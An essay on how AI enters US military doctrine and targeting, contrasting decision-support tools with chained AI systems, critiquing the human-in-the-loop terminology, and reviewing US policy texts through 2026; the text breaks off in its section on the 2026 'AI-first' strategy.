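# Artificial intelligence in military doctrine, and how it differs from decision-support tools

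## Doctrine, military decisions and the tools that support them

Military doctrine is the officially endorsed guidance on how an armed force plans and operates. Officers learn it at staff college, and it gives headquarters that have never worked together a shared vocabulary. Several armed forces are now writing artificial intelligence (AI) into their doctrine, and most of these texts present AI as support for human judgement.

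A decision-support tool gives a person information or advice on a decision that the person can still examine and make independently. Armed forces increasingly field systems that do more than this. These systems link several AI components, each feeding the next, and the chain as a whole determines which options reach a person and when. The literature has no agreed name for such a chain, so "interdependent AI system" is used here as a working label. The usual term, AI decision-support system (AI-DSS), covers both simple tools and these chains, so the two are easily confused. If a commander approves an option that such a chain found, ranked and displayed, it is debatable whether the commander still decided anything. Answering that question requires knowing how armed forces make decisions.

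### What doctrine binds and what it does not

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes doctrine as a body of officially approved ideas that gives a force a common frame of reference for solving military problems. The Air Force also calls doctrine "authoritative and informational, but not directive". An officer ought to have a reason for ignoring doctrine, because the leadership has approved it, but it does not order anyone to do anything.

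Orders come from sources other than doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the US services, distinguish policy, which can direct, assign tasks and prescribe capabilities, from doctrine, which supplies authoritative guidance and standard terminology. Where the two conflict, policy takes precedence. Law ranks above both. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, limits whom and what a force may attack, and no commander can waive it. Rules of engagement are orders that specify when and against whom units may use force. They are often narrower than the law because governments also use them to impose political limits. At the lowest level, a headquarters' own standing procedures turn all of this into routine, such as who sends which form to whom and by what hour.

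US doctrine has also become less binding. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting doctrine that all the US services share, still required commanders to follow doctrine unless they judged that exceptional circumstances dictated otherwise. Since 1 January 2019, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, joint doctrine "constitutes official advice" and the commander's judgment is "paramount in all situations", so commanders no longer need exceptional circumstances to depart from doctrine.

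A sentence that calls for a human to review an AI system's output is advice in a doctrine publication but binding in a policy directive. Both kinds of text can apply to the same piece of staff work. For example, the Joint Chiefs' targeting publication is doctrine, but it refers readers to numbered instructions from the chairman, which count as policy, for the standards that a target file must meet and the method of estimating harm to civilians.

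Doctrines can also conflict. Joint doctrine takes precedence over a single service's, and US commanders in a coalition follow multinational doctrine that the United States has ratified. The United States can attach reservations when it ratifies. For example, it reserves the right to follow its own doctrine instead of NATO's on joint targeting, because it defines "target" more narrowly than the alliance does.

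### How a staff plans an operation

AI enters military decisions mainly through two procedures. The more general one is the planning process, which has seven steps in *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, a summary of US doctrine by the commercial publisher The Lightning Press. NDU Press (2017), the publishing house of the US National Defense University, called the steps "time-tested" and said their core was unchanged.

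Suppose a headquarters is ordered to secure a port. Planning initiation is when an order or a crisis sets the staff to work. In mission analysis, the staff establish what the higher headquarters wants, which tasks it stated and which it implied, what limits apply, and what they have to assume because they cannot find out. They then produce a short statement of the operation's purpose and the conditions that would count as success.

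The staff then develop courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the mission, such as landing troops from the sea or seizing the airfield first and advancing overland. In the analysis and wargaming step, officers play out each option move by move against colleagues acting as the enemy, to find where it fails. They then compare the remaining options on common criteria such as speed, risk and demand on supplies. The commander approves one, alters it, or sends the staff back to reconsider. In the last step, the staff turn the approved option into a plan or order that subordinate units can carry out. *Introduction to the Joint Operation Planning Process (JOPP)*, a course sheet from the U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy, adds an assessment of the plan at the end.

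The commander chooses a course of action in the sixth of seven steps, but is involved earlier. *AI in Military C2-Systems*, an article by van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues published by NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, describes how commanders approve intermediate products and give direction at set points in the battle rhythm, a fixed schedule of meetings and briefings. The article also uses a definition from Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both decision research and AI, who described a decision as the selection of one course of action from several, made with limited information and limited powers of thought. On that definition, whoever writes the options has a part in the decision. Staff officers have always had such a part, but a commander can ask them why they dropped an option.

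### The targeting cycle

The other procedure is targeting, which the U.S. Air Force and the Joint Chiefs define in nearly the same words as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to each. The response need not be a weapon. In one Air Force example, an enemy buys satellite pictures of troop movements, and a commander might ask another part of government to buy the pictures first. The joint targeting cycle has six phases, some of which can run at the same time.

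In Phase 1, the commander sets objectives, guidance and intent. This includes ranking priorities, stating how certain an identification must be, specifying which fleeting targets justify an immediate response, and delegating or keeping the authority to validate targets and approve lists. Everything later in the cycle refers back to these choices.

Most of the analysis takes place in phase 2, target development and prioritisation. Analysts start with the system the depot belongs to, in this case the enemy's fuel supply, from wells and pipelines through refineries to storage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give them two headings, criticality and vulnerability. Criticality covers how much a part contributes, how long its loss would take to be felt at the front, how fast the enemy could repair it, and how much it produces. Vulnerability includes spare capacity, reserves, dispersal, mobility and physical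 construction. A depot that looks important may matter little if the enemy holds months of fuel elsewhere.

If the depot survives this, it begins a passage through a series of lists:

- An analyst nominates it for development and opens an electronic folder on it. Once the research meets a set standard, the depot becomes a candidate target.
- Intelligence agencies may vet it, checking that the depot is what the folder claims. Vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs reserve it for objects at high risk of misidentification or with a possible civilian use, since vetting everything would swamp the agencies, and an agency's doubts do not restrict the commander's authority to strike.
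- A validation board checks the depot against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. It then goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some kinds of action against it are off limits.
- The air, land or maritime component nominates it for attack in a particular period. Staff merge all such nominations into one prioritised list, and the joint force commander approves that list.

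Hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places are on a separate no-strike list, which the Joint Chiefs say is not a target list.

The word "nominate" appears at both the start and the end of this passage, so a press report that an AI system "nominates targets" could mean two very different things. The system may suggest objects worth a folder, before any checking has been done, or it may propose validated targets for the next day's strikes.

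In phase 3, capabilities analysis, specialists identify which features of the depot would stop it from functioning if hit, assign possible means to each, discard those that are infeasible, and estimate the effects of the rest. Weaponeering is the calculation of which weapon, and how many, would achieve a given result. Trained and certified personnel normally estimate the likely collateral damage. The Joint Chiefs caution that each estimate holds for particular conditions, and that small changes in them can invalidate it.

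Phase 4 is the commander's decision and the assignment of forces. Once the commander approves all or part of the prioritised list, staff match aircraft, sensors and other assets to targets and issue tasking orders. In phase 5, the units given these orders plan and carry out their missions. The Air Force expects commanders and planners in those units to also make sure that their targeting information is valid and accurate. Phase 6 is combat assessment, an evaluation of whether the strike had the intended effect and what should follow. Its findings inform the next round of guidance.

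All this describes deliberate targeting, which is used when time allows. Dynamic targeting deals with targets identified too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours, and compresses the work into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting and engaging. The same general standards of diligence apply, but the Joint Chiefs concede that analysts may not characterise such targets in the same detail before an attack. A machine that searches quickly would appeal most in dynamic targeting, where people also have the least time to check its work.

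### The observe-orient-decide-act loop

Writers on military AI often explain that appeal with a model from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. In Boyd's account, a fighter or an organisation observes what is happening, orients itself by working out what the observations mean, decides, acts, and observes the result. Whoever completes this loop faster can act before the opponent has made sense of the previous move. The model is looser than either staff procedure, with no boards, lists or legal checks. Van Rijn and colleagues therefore prefer a more detailed NATO cycle of collecting, decision-making and effecting, which lets them examine more closely where a technology enters. Speed counts as an advantage in both models.

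### From decision trees to agents

Computer systems that support decisions in parts of this loop date back to the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). The early ones relied on intricate decision trees, in which specialists wrote down what followed from each answer. Later developers built more subject knowledge into the branches. Such a system can output a classification or recommendation that its makers foresaw, and a sceptical user can, at least in principle, trace the branch that led to it.

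With machine learning, developers build these systems by training a model on large amounts of data instead of writing the rules themselves. The model learns patterns that let it produce an output for a case nobody described in advance. That output might be a label on an image ("tank"), a track of a moving vehicle, a flagged anomaly in radio traffic or a ranking. The model has no hand-written rules to inspect, and the quality of its output depends on how closely the new case resembles the training data. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, one of the chief limits of AI decision support is that systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from the ones they were trained on.

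Large language models are trained on huge quantities of text to generate text. Wood and colleagues report that vendors advertise them for briefings, draft reports and narrative explanations, and van Rijn and colleagues expect them to suggest courses of action as well. These uses extend machine support to the written staff work in planning, where earlier tools had little to contribute. They also introduce a new kind of error. CSET warns that language models can present false information in confident language and fabricate justifications for it. Staff officers therefore have to check the reasons a model gives as well as its answer.

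An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a series of steps towards a goal with limited human direction. An agent asked for options against the fuel depot might search a database, run a weaponeering program, discard half the results and write up the rest. Its output can be a finished product or an action in another computer system. In either case, the agent has made several intermediate choices before a person sees the result.

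Newer kinds of tool have not replaced the older ones. Palantir, a US software company, sells a platform called MetaConstellation. According to Wood and colleagues, it combines satellite, radar and social-media data, uses machine-learning models to detect objects and parse text, sends alerts when user-set conditions are met, and answers questions in plain English. A developer in the 1970s would have recognised the alerts. Much of this description rests on Palantir's own claims, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny.

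Tools also differ in whether their output describes, predicts or prescribes, a distinction drawn by Van Rijn and colleagues. For the depot, a descriptive output would be that the number of fuel lorries has doubled since Monday; a predictive one, that an armoured brigade will move within two days; and a prescriptive one, that the depot should be struck before the bridge. CSET is most doubtful about prediction. Good models exist for forecasts based on physical laws, such as the flight of a projectile, but forecasts of what people will do lack both accurate models and directly observed data, and data on combat is scarce in any case. This is a reason to trust a machine more in weaponeering than in a wargame against a thinking enemy.

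Descriptive tools can shape a decision as much as prescriptive tools, which are closer to the decision and attract most of the worry. If analysts rely on an image classifier to find fuel depots, a depot it fails to label may never get a target folder, and no commander will be asked about it.

### In, on and out of the loop

An inset in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) defines three phrases central to the debate about how much of this a person should control. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person decides, as when a commander must approve each strike. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by default but a person can veto it, as when an operator watches an automatic defence and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, a person cannot intervene. The inset includes a disclaimer that it is not endorsed as policy,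 so these definitions are not binding, and some critics argue that the terms are misleading.

Whether the person who approves an action still decides it depends partly on what "decide" means, which researchers have to settle through conceptual analysis before they can look for deciding in a headquarters. Doctrine and policy texts show what a force has told its people to do, which is rather weak evidence of what they do. Legal and ethical argument provides a standard for what a commander has to know, and be able to question, before an approval carries responsibility. Experiments can test whether machine-generated plans are good enough to rely on, and experiments and surveys can test whether the people who receive the plans notice when they are not. Observing systems in use gives the most direct evidence of practice, but secrecy limits it, and much of what is public comes from armed forces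 and vendors with an interest in the answer. Reports of failures can show how an approval came to mean little in a particular case, but seldom how often that happens.

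## Conceptual analysis: when a tool becomes part of the decision

A decision-support tool leaves the person able to decide independently, but a chain of AI components can remove that independence without anyone noticing. The commander at the end of the chain thinks about the recommendation and approves it in good faith, although the components have already determined what the commander considers.

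E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions* traces this to the nature of decisions. It treats a decision as the output of a process, so any AI component in that process shapes the output, whoever has the final say. The article compares this to a cook following a recipe who uses chilli powder instead of nutmeg, which changes the dinner before it is served. The diner can still refuse to eat, but that is only a small part of what they might have wanted to decide.

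The article's military example is the decision point, a moment in an operation when the staff expect the commander to have to choose. Because time will be short, the staff list the choices beforehand in a decision support matrix, essentially a spreadsheet that links possible events to prepared responses. In the operation to secure a port, one row might specify that if enemy armour reaches the river, the commander either commits the reserve or destroys the bridge. Suppose an AI system monitors incoming reports for signs of the armour. Although the system recommends nothing, it determines when the commander faces the choice, and perhaps whether the choice arises at all.

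The process view rightly focuses on how decisions are made, but it provides no threshold separating components that inform a decision from those that partly make it. Maps and weather forecasts shape decisions, but nobody thinks the forecaster makes them.

### What the loop terms miss

Many officials would draw that line with the loop terms and hold that a human still decides as long as a person is in the loop, or at least on it. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the US Department of Defense should stop assessing AI this way. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, bases his objections mostly on cases that the terms fit badly.

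Whether a person is in or on the loop depends partly on which process the loop is taken to cover. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver, who still steers and switches the system on and off, is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a safe distance. The same problem arises with the US Air Force's planned "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that takes general instructions from a pilot flying nearby and works out the rest. One might place that pilot on the loop, but DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person who only gives the initial order to be out of it. *Principles into Practice*, a British text on military AI, adds that human involvement can change during an operation, so that the correct label may change too.

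The terms also set no minimum for what the person must do. The US Army's C-RAM gun system automatically detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has very little time before the gun fires hundreds of rounds. DiNapoli quotes a former operator who thought this was close to the limit of human reaction, and some critics class such an operator as out of the loop. Yet the operator is present and presses a button, which is all that "in the loop" requires. A person on the loop, who supervises a running system, may have less control. Leins, in *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*, doubts that such a supervisor could pause, question and stop the system as Stanislav Petrov could in 1983, when the Soviet officer judged a missile warning false.

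Loop terms also focus attention on operators rather than on the people who designed the controls. DiNapoli's example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli's last objection is that the phrase arranges people around a machine when war is a human activity. He regards this as perhaps his most fundamental objection, but it is less persuasive than the others because it concerns emphasis rather than any case that the terms misclassify.

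The phrase has less official standing than its popularity suggests. According to Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), defence officials routinely assure audiences that policy guarantees a human in the loop, although the Department of Defense has never had such a policy. (The White House did use the phrase in 2024, for decisions about nuclear weapons.)

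The terms are still useful. DiNapoli grants that they work for simple, self-contained systems, and *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) keeps them but divides them into finer categories, on the grounds that different arrangements of person and machine fail in different ways. For a chain of components, though, the terms describe a person's position relative to one step, usually the last. DiNapoli would rather assess the "hybrid human-machine system" as a whole, with its many inputs, outputs and dispersed decisions.

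### Which system, and which connection

Wood and colleagues have a similar complaint about the word "AI". They want researchers and regulators to name the system they mean, because a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. They compare two intelligence products. Clearview AI matches faces against billions of photographs gathered from the internet, so the obvious worries are false matches and bias linked to people's appearance. Primer's software transcribes, translates and summarises intercepted radio traffic. Appearance is irrelevant to it, but it might flag a harmless local expression as suspicious if its makers trained it on too little of the dialect. A rule against "AI bias" in general could easily fail to cover one of these faults.

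Within decision support, Wood and colleagues separate intelligence processing, which relieves people of analytical work, from target nomination, which may relieve them of choosing who lives or dies. They concede in a footnote that both kinds of system can make the same mistake, with equal severity and inaccuracy. The difference lies in what the output is for. When the systems are chained, that difference disappears because the intelligence product becomes the input to target nomination. For example, a mislabelled building that would otherwise be a minor analytical error can become the basis for a target folder.

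Naming the system is therefore necessary but not enough. Wood and colleagues observe that a platform combining several models is susceptible to the problems of each. It can also have problems that none of its parts has alone, and a list of parts would not reveal them. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025), both at the US National Defense University, point out that one autonomous function does not make a whole system autonomous. Conversely, components that each only advise may together form a system that does more than advise. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* uses the term "distributed agency" for the way people and multiple networked systems share in decisions.

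### Five tests

The five questions below bring together points that different authors make separately. None of those authors proposes them as a set.

1. Can the person reach the evidence without the system? Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, define meaningful involvement as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's outputs. Challenging an output requires something to challenge it with.
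2. Does one component's output become another's input? DiNapoli's webs of inputs and outputs and the multi-model platforms that Wood and colleagues describe both have this property.
3. Does the system settle which options the person sees, and when? This comes from Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, who describes AI that filters information and sequences options.
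4. Does action follow unless someone objects? The narrow window in which a C-RAM operator can act shows why the default matters.
5. Do results flow back into the data? In the first part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano warn that forces may view the effects of an action through the same data systems that informed it, and so infer outcomes they never observe.

An interdependent AI system, by definition, meets both the second and third conditions. The other three concern how easily someone could detect and undo a mistake. Most of the danger comes from combinations of these conditions. A system whose components used one another's outputs, but which left the evidence open, waited for a decision and had its results checked by outside observers, would be interdependent and still fairly safe to rely on.

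### One decision made twice

In the first version of the enemy fuel depot example, an analyst has a stand-alone image classifier. The analyst loads a satellite picture, and the software draws a box around some tanks and labels them as fuel storage. The analyst can check the label by looking for pipes and loading bays in the picture, requesting a second pass by the satellite or asking a colleague who knows the region. If these checks support the label, the analyst opens a target folder, and other people do the vetting, validation and weaponeering. Nothing happens unless the analyst acts. The classifier does influence which sites get attention, especially if analysts stop looking at pictures without boxes, but anyone who doubts it can still open those pictures.

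Now suppose a chain handles the same site. A detector labels the tanks. A fusion component combines the label with radio intercepts and the tracks of lorries, and produces a single confidence score. When the score passes a set level, a nominating component drafts an entry for the target list. Another component matches the entry with available aircraft and weapons, and the last one ranks all such pairings by expected effect, speed and risk. The commander's screen shows the top three, with the depot second. (This chain is a composite for illustration, not a description of Maven, the US military's best-known targeting platform, or of any other product.)

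The picture is still in a database, but finding it means tracing back through four components, and nobody can tell any longer from the confidence score how much of it came from the picture. The depot's rank is equally hard to interpret. It might be second because it matters less than the first target or because the right aircraft are elsewhere today, and these are very different reasons to choose something else. The commander will not see the fourth option at all. The timing is also different, because the depot appeared when a score crossed a threshold rather than when somebody asked about fuel.

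The question about defaults applies even though the commander must approve the strike. If the software reserves an aircraft for each high-ranking option, approving the strike on the depot takes no extra work, whereas rejecting it means reorganising the day's flights. Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), an opinion article by Annett and Giordano, makes the general point that by the time a system requests approval for a strike, algorithms may already have positioned forces and prioritised targets in ways that constrain the answer.

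After the strike, the detector finds burnt storage tanks and the fusion component registers a sharp fall in lorry traffic. The record shows a successful attack on the fuel supply. It would look the same if the site had been a dairy with large steel tanks, because the lorries would have stopped coming there too. In that case, developers who later retrain the detector on confirmed strikes would train it to classify dairies as fuel depots.

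A loop diagram would show a human in both versions. Neither involves an autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets without human intervention once someone activates it. According to Opinio Juris' *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024), ten years of United Nations discussion about such weapons have overshadowed systems like the second. Researchers have begun to correct this. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun compare where in the targeting cycle forces use each technology.

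### When a second check adds nothing

A simple calculation with invented figures shows another weakness in the chain. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate sites, 100 of them real targets, and each component flags 90% of the real targets and 10% of the other sites.

The first component flags 90 of the 100 real targets and 90 of the 900 other sites. Half the entries on its list are therefore wrong, even though it classifies 90% of sites correctly, because harmless sites far outnumber real targets.

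Suppose a second component examines the 180 flagged sites. If its errors are independent of the first component's, it flags 81 of the 90 real targets and 9 of the 90 others, so 90% of the sites flagged by both components are real targets. If it only repeats the first component's results, it flags all 180 sites, and half of them are still not real targets.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

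odds after a flag = odds before it × (chance of a flag if the target is real ÷ chance of a flag if it is not)

The odds start at 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. The ratio for each component is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so one flag raises the odds to 1 to 1, and a second, independent flag raises them to 9 to 1.

The second multiplication by 9 is valid only if the two components' flags are conditionally independent. Among real targets, the second component must be just as likely to flag a site whether or not the first one did, and the same must hold among the other sites. A component that copies the first will flag every site the first one flagged, whether or not the target is real, so its flag multiplies the odds by 1 instead of 9 and leaves them unchanged.

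This condition is hard to meet because the harmless sites that fool the first component are the ones that look like targets, such as dairies with steel tanks. They will tend to fool a second component as well. Most real pairs of components probably fall between full independence and copying. The third row below assumes that the second component copies the first component's answer half the time and judges independently otherwise.

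| Arrangement | Real targets on the final list | Other sites on the final list | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component alone | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Independent second check | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Second check that copies half the time | 85.5 (average) | 49.5 (average) | 63% |
| Second check that always copies | 90 | 90 | 50% |

A double flag looks the same on the commander's screen in all of these cases, but the difference shows over many flags. Half of the first component's 180 flags are wrong, so a useful second check must reject many of them, and the independent one rejects 90. A second check that almost never disagrees with the first component is probably not catching its errors.

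Components can share errors for several reasons. In the chain above, the fusion component takes the detector's label as one of its inputs, so its high score partly repeats the detector's flag. Two components may also be adapted from the same model. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) observes that there is often only one "best" model for a given set of data, and that developers who adapt it to a new task change only a small part of it, so its weaknesses are likely to survive. The paper is mainly concerned with enemies who study a public model to find ways of deceiving it, but ordinary mistakes would carry over in the same way. It proposes building diverse models that do the same job redundantly. By contrast, a US National Security Memorandum of October 2024, quoted by DiNapoli, predicted that systems with "a shared, multi-purpose AI capability"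 might take over many functions of separate, purpose-built tools. Such systems may well be cheaper and easier to maintain, but agreement between their functions would be less informative.

An independent second check also discards 9 real targets, in addition to the 10 that the first component missed. No later component can recover those 10, because none receives them. The same error rates can also produce a less accurate list where real targets are rarer. In an area with only 10 real targets among 1,000 candidates, the first component's list would be about 8% right, and even two independent checks would raise that only to 45%. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a commander who does not know roughly how many real targets there are. Whether people discount a repeated flag is a separate, empirical question about automation bias.

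### Decision-based AI and authority that moves

If the commander's approval comes too late, one response is to move the commander's authority elsewhere. Annett has developed this idea through several publications in 2026, beginning with her essay on "decision-based" AI. She uses the term for AI that structures choices and treats the resulting "decision-space" as something armed forces fight over. A force that filters information, sequences options and speeds up commitment can narrow how its enemy can respond. The essay focuses on this effect on the enemy, though Annett adds that it also compresses "opportunities for political intervention". In *Losing the Loop*, she and Giordano apply much the same analysis to a force's own operators, whose independent judgement suffers when a system ranks, frames and narrows what they see.

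The second part of *Losing the Loop* sorts systems into five levels, from assistive AI that recommends to highly autonomous systems that act on their own across complex environments. In this account, judgement is already constrained at the second level, advisory AI, where a person still holds primary authority but the system's framing affects their perception before they begin to deliberate. A force could therefore keep every weapon under human command and still have the problem. Annett and Giordano also write that early intelligence and surveillance systems have demonstrated this narrowing of judgement, but they name no such systems, so the claim is best read as a hypothesis.

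Annett proposes that human authority should shift with tempo, uncertainty and the risk of escalation. A person would be in the loop for decisions that commit the force, where legal clarity and control of escalation matter most, and on the loop for fast work. Annett adds a third position, "near the loop", from which a person continuously influences framing, thresholds and intent. In the fuel depot example, the system might track lorries under supervision but require a person's decision before a strike near a border.

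Her criteria can conflict, because a crisis often combines high tempo, which favours giving authority to the machine, with a high risk of escalation, which favours leaving it with a person. The second part of *Losing the Loop* comes closest to resolving this, with mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds and decision logs that others can audit. It remains unclear who would transfer authority between the person and the machine. If software measures the tempo and switches the mode, it also determines whether to involve a person, which is the kind of choice the authority was supposed to cover.

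The Breaking Defense article describes Annett and Giordano's wider model, Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm). They would have developers build the commander's intent into the software beforehand, because they consider approval at the end too late and approval at every step too slow. The article represents an AI agent's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), with slow-changing matters such as intent and policy at the low frequencies and quick reactions to local conditions at the high ones. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or damps each part of the spectrum according to priorities and acceptable risk, much as an equaliser adjusts bass and treble. The result, S(f), is the system's actual behaviour.

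This is closer to a metaphor than a method, because the article does not explain how to measure the frequency of a decision or how an instruction such as "take the port intact" becomes a weight. It also defines S(f) inconsistently, as realised behaviour in the text and as supervisory constraints in the caption to its diagram. New loop terms seem to be as ambiguous as the old ones. The meaning of "near the loop" has shifted from continuous influence in Annett's essay to, in this article, AI working within a niche where people can be in or on the loop as circumstances require.

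The underlying idea has a precedent. Feldman and colleagues describe how a warship with the Aegis air-defence system prepares for a deployment. A board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the mission and writes packages of semi-automatic and fully automatic behaviour, which the captain can then activate. People exercise their authority in advance, and they understand the system and the mission. But air defence is a narrow problem. *AI Enabled Decisions* asks how confident military personnel can be that code will capture a political objective, particularly if the objective changes during the war.

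*A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) presents the latest version of the SYNTHComm model and applies it to ordinary staff work in the Military Decision-Making Process, the US Army's planning procedure. It defines complementary roles for commanders, staffs and AI systems at each stage. This is more practical than a spectrum, because officers know the stages and could test a division of labour in an exercise. The division also has to cover what passes from one stage to the next. If a machine filters the mission analysis, staff officers who write every course of action themselves will still miss the options that depended on what it removed.

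With SYNTHComm, a commander would decide largely by setting constraints and weights, perhaps weeks earlier, and the later approval would matter less. *Losing the Loop* allows for this by defining meaningful involvement to include control "at the point of decision or through upstream design authority". This definition is broad enough to count a person who approved a threshold in peacetime as meaningfully involved in a strike that nobody had foreseen. Whether that person should also bear legal responsibility is a further question, and Dorsey and Bo (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that scholars have given decision-support systems comparatively little attention.

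### Human staffs filter too

A sceptical staff officer might find this familiar. Commanders have never seen the raw evidence for most of what they approve. Staffs discard options, summarise reports and present three courses of action out of the dozens they could have written. They also repeat one another's errors, as when a mistaken intelligence estimate passes from briefing to briefing and gains credibility each time. The decision support matrix restricted commanders' choices long before anyone connected AI to it, and *AI Enabled Decisions* cites scholarship on how decision points can make command inflexible. On this view, the five tests detect organisation rather than AI, and a chain differs from a headquarters only in degree.

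Much of this is correct. A large headquarters would fail several of the tests. One section's output is another's input, the staff control what the commander sees and when, and the units that carried out an attack often help to report how well it went. A chain built from diverse models, whose discarded options can be inspected, might serve a commander better than a tired staff that wants to please. The work discussed here does not compare how often human staffs and AI chains repeat their own errors, so it cannot support a claim that the staffs do better.

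But differences of degree can be large enough to matter. Two intelligence officers who attended the same school share some assumptions, but they have different memories and rivalries, and one of them may have driven past the dairy. Two copies of a model share every blind spot, so if a force installs the same model in all its headquarters, they can all make the same mistake on the same day, and their agreement will look like corroboration. The odds formula applies to both officers and software, but the result depends on how much their errors overlap, and copying software is the easiest way to make them overlap completely.

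Human staffs are also slow, and some of the delay is useful. Annett and Giordano argue that friction used to force people to pause and reflect, and that AI removes it. A doubtful report that takes six hours to reach the commander passes several people who might question it. A chain can deliver the same report in seconds. If the commander then questions the chain as they would a staff officer, they may get only fabricated reasons, a problem CSET warned of in language models.

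The sceptic is therefore right that the difference is one of degree, which means a headquarters can measure it. It can record how often a second component rejects what the first one flagged, how long the commander has before the default takes effect, and whether anyone opens the options the ranking left out. If the second component almost never rejects a flag, the commander should treat agreement between the two components as one flag rather than two.

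## United States doctrine and policy texts

A headquarters will probably take such measurements only if policy requires it or doctrine recommends it. US officials have written much more about adopting AI quickly than about checking its output. Older US texts describe AI as equipment that a person uses, while some from 2026 give it a part in the decision.

The texts show what the officials who signed them intend and who has authority to do what. Practice can differ, because a headquarters can carry out a required review carelessly or use a system for years before anyone writes doctrine about it.

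### Directive 3000.09

The oldest of the texts is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (DoDD 3000.09), *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It is policy, so it binds the department. The first version, from November 2012, defined autonomous weapons by their ability to "select and engage targets" on their own. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the directive aimed to make "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. The department listed possible causes of such engagements, including coding errors, enemy cyber attacks, human error, and failures in human-machine interaction.

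Emmons (2023), in *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive*, reported that the US Defense Department reissued the directive on 25 January 2023 and set up a working group on autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, called the changes "relatively minor". According to Breaking Defense, he told reporters that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. He also stressed that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

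The directive does require a review. According to a June 2026 Bloomberg News report, republished by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, the standard is that the weapon's design must let its commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This falls well short of the "meaningful human control" that many campaigners want. The standard also applies to design, so a weapon could meet it even if a hurried operator never exercises that judgement.

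The directive treats autonomy as a property of weapons. It has little bearing on whether AI is a tool or part of the decision, because it does not cover the staff work that determines which weapon to activate and against which target.

### Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1

The U.S. Air Force published Doctrine Note 25-1 on AI in April 2025. Its announcement, *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting*, recommends the note as a reference for operational and strategic planning.

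The U.S. Air Force concedes in the note that AI has no official definition, so readers must work out which advice suits which system. A rule-based alert and a chain of language-model agents both count as AI, but they need very different kinds of checking. Wood and colleagues object to the word "AI" for much the same reason.

In its note, the Air Force recommends human-machine teaming, in which people and machines divide a task. Under this approach, people still exercise judgement, although "teaming" suggests that the machine is more than a tool. The more serious the consequences of a mistake, the more human judgement the task needs.

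This rule is sensible for a single tool but harder to apply to a chain of tools, where the harm from an error depends on how the output is used next. Mislabelling a dairy as a "fuel depot" wastes a few minutes if an analyst examines every labelled picture, but it could kill the dairy's workers if the label goes straight to a component that nominates targets. Developers who assessed the classifier by itself would probably conclude that it needed only light supervision. To apply the rule properly, they would have to trace each output to its final use and set the level of human judgement by the worst result that use could have.

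The Air Force also warns that AI may lower the threshold for conflict. Checks on individual strikes cannot address this risk because it concerns whether leaders choose to fight.

An appendix to the note lists questions to ask before building a system, when developers can still change which component feeds which. The note is not policy, so nobody has to answer them. Of the texts from 2025 and 2026, the note comes closest to describing AI as support for a person who decides.

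### The "AI-first" strategy

On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. The Department of War is the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense. The strategy was one of three coordinated memoranda from that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. Under the strategy, the department is to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). In US terms the document is policy because Hegseth uses it to give orders and set deadlines, although some commentators call it a doctrine.

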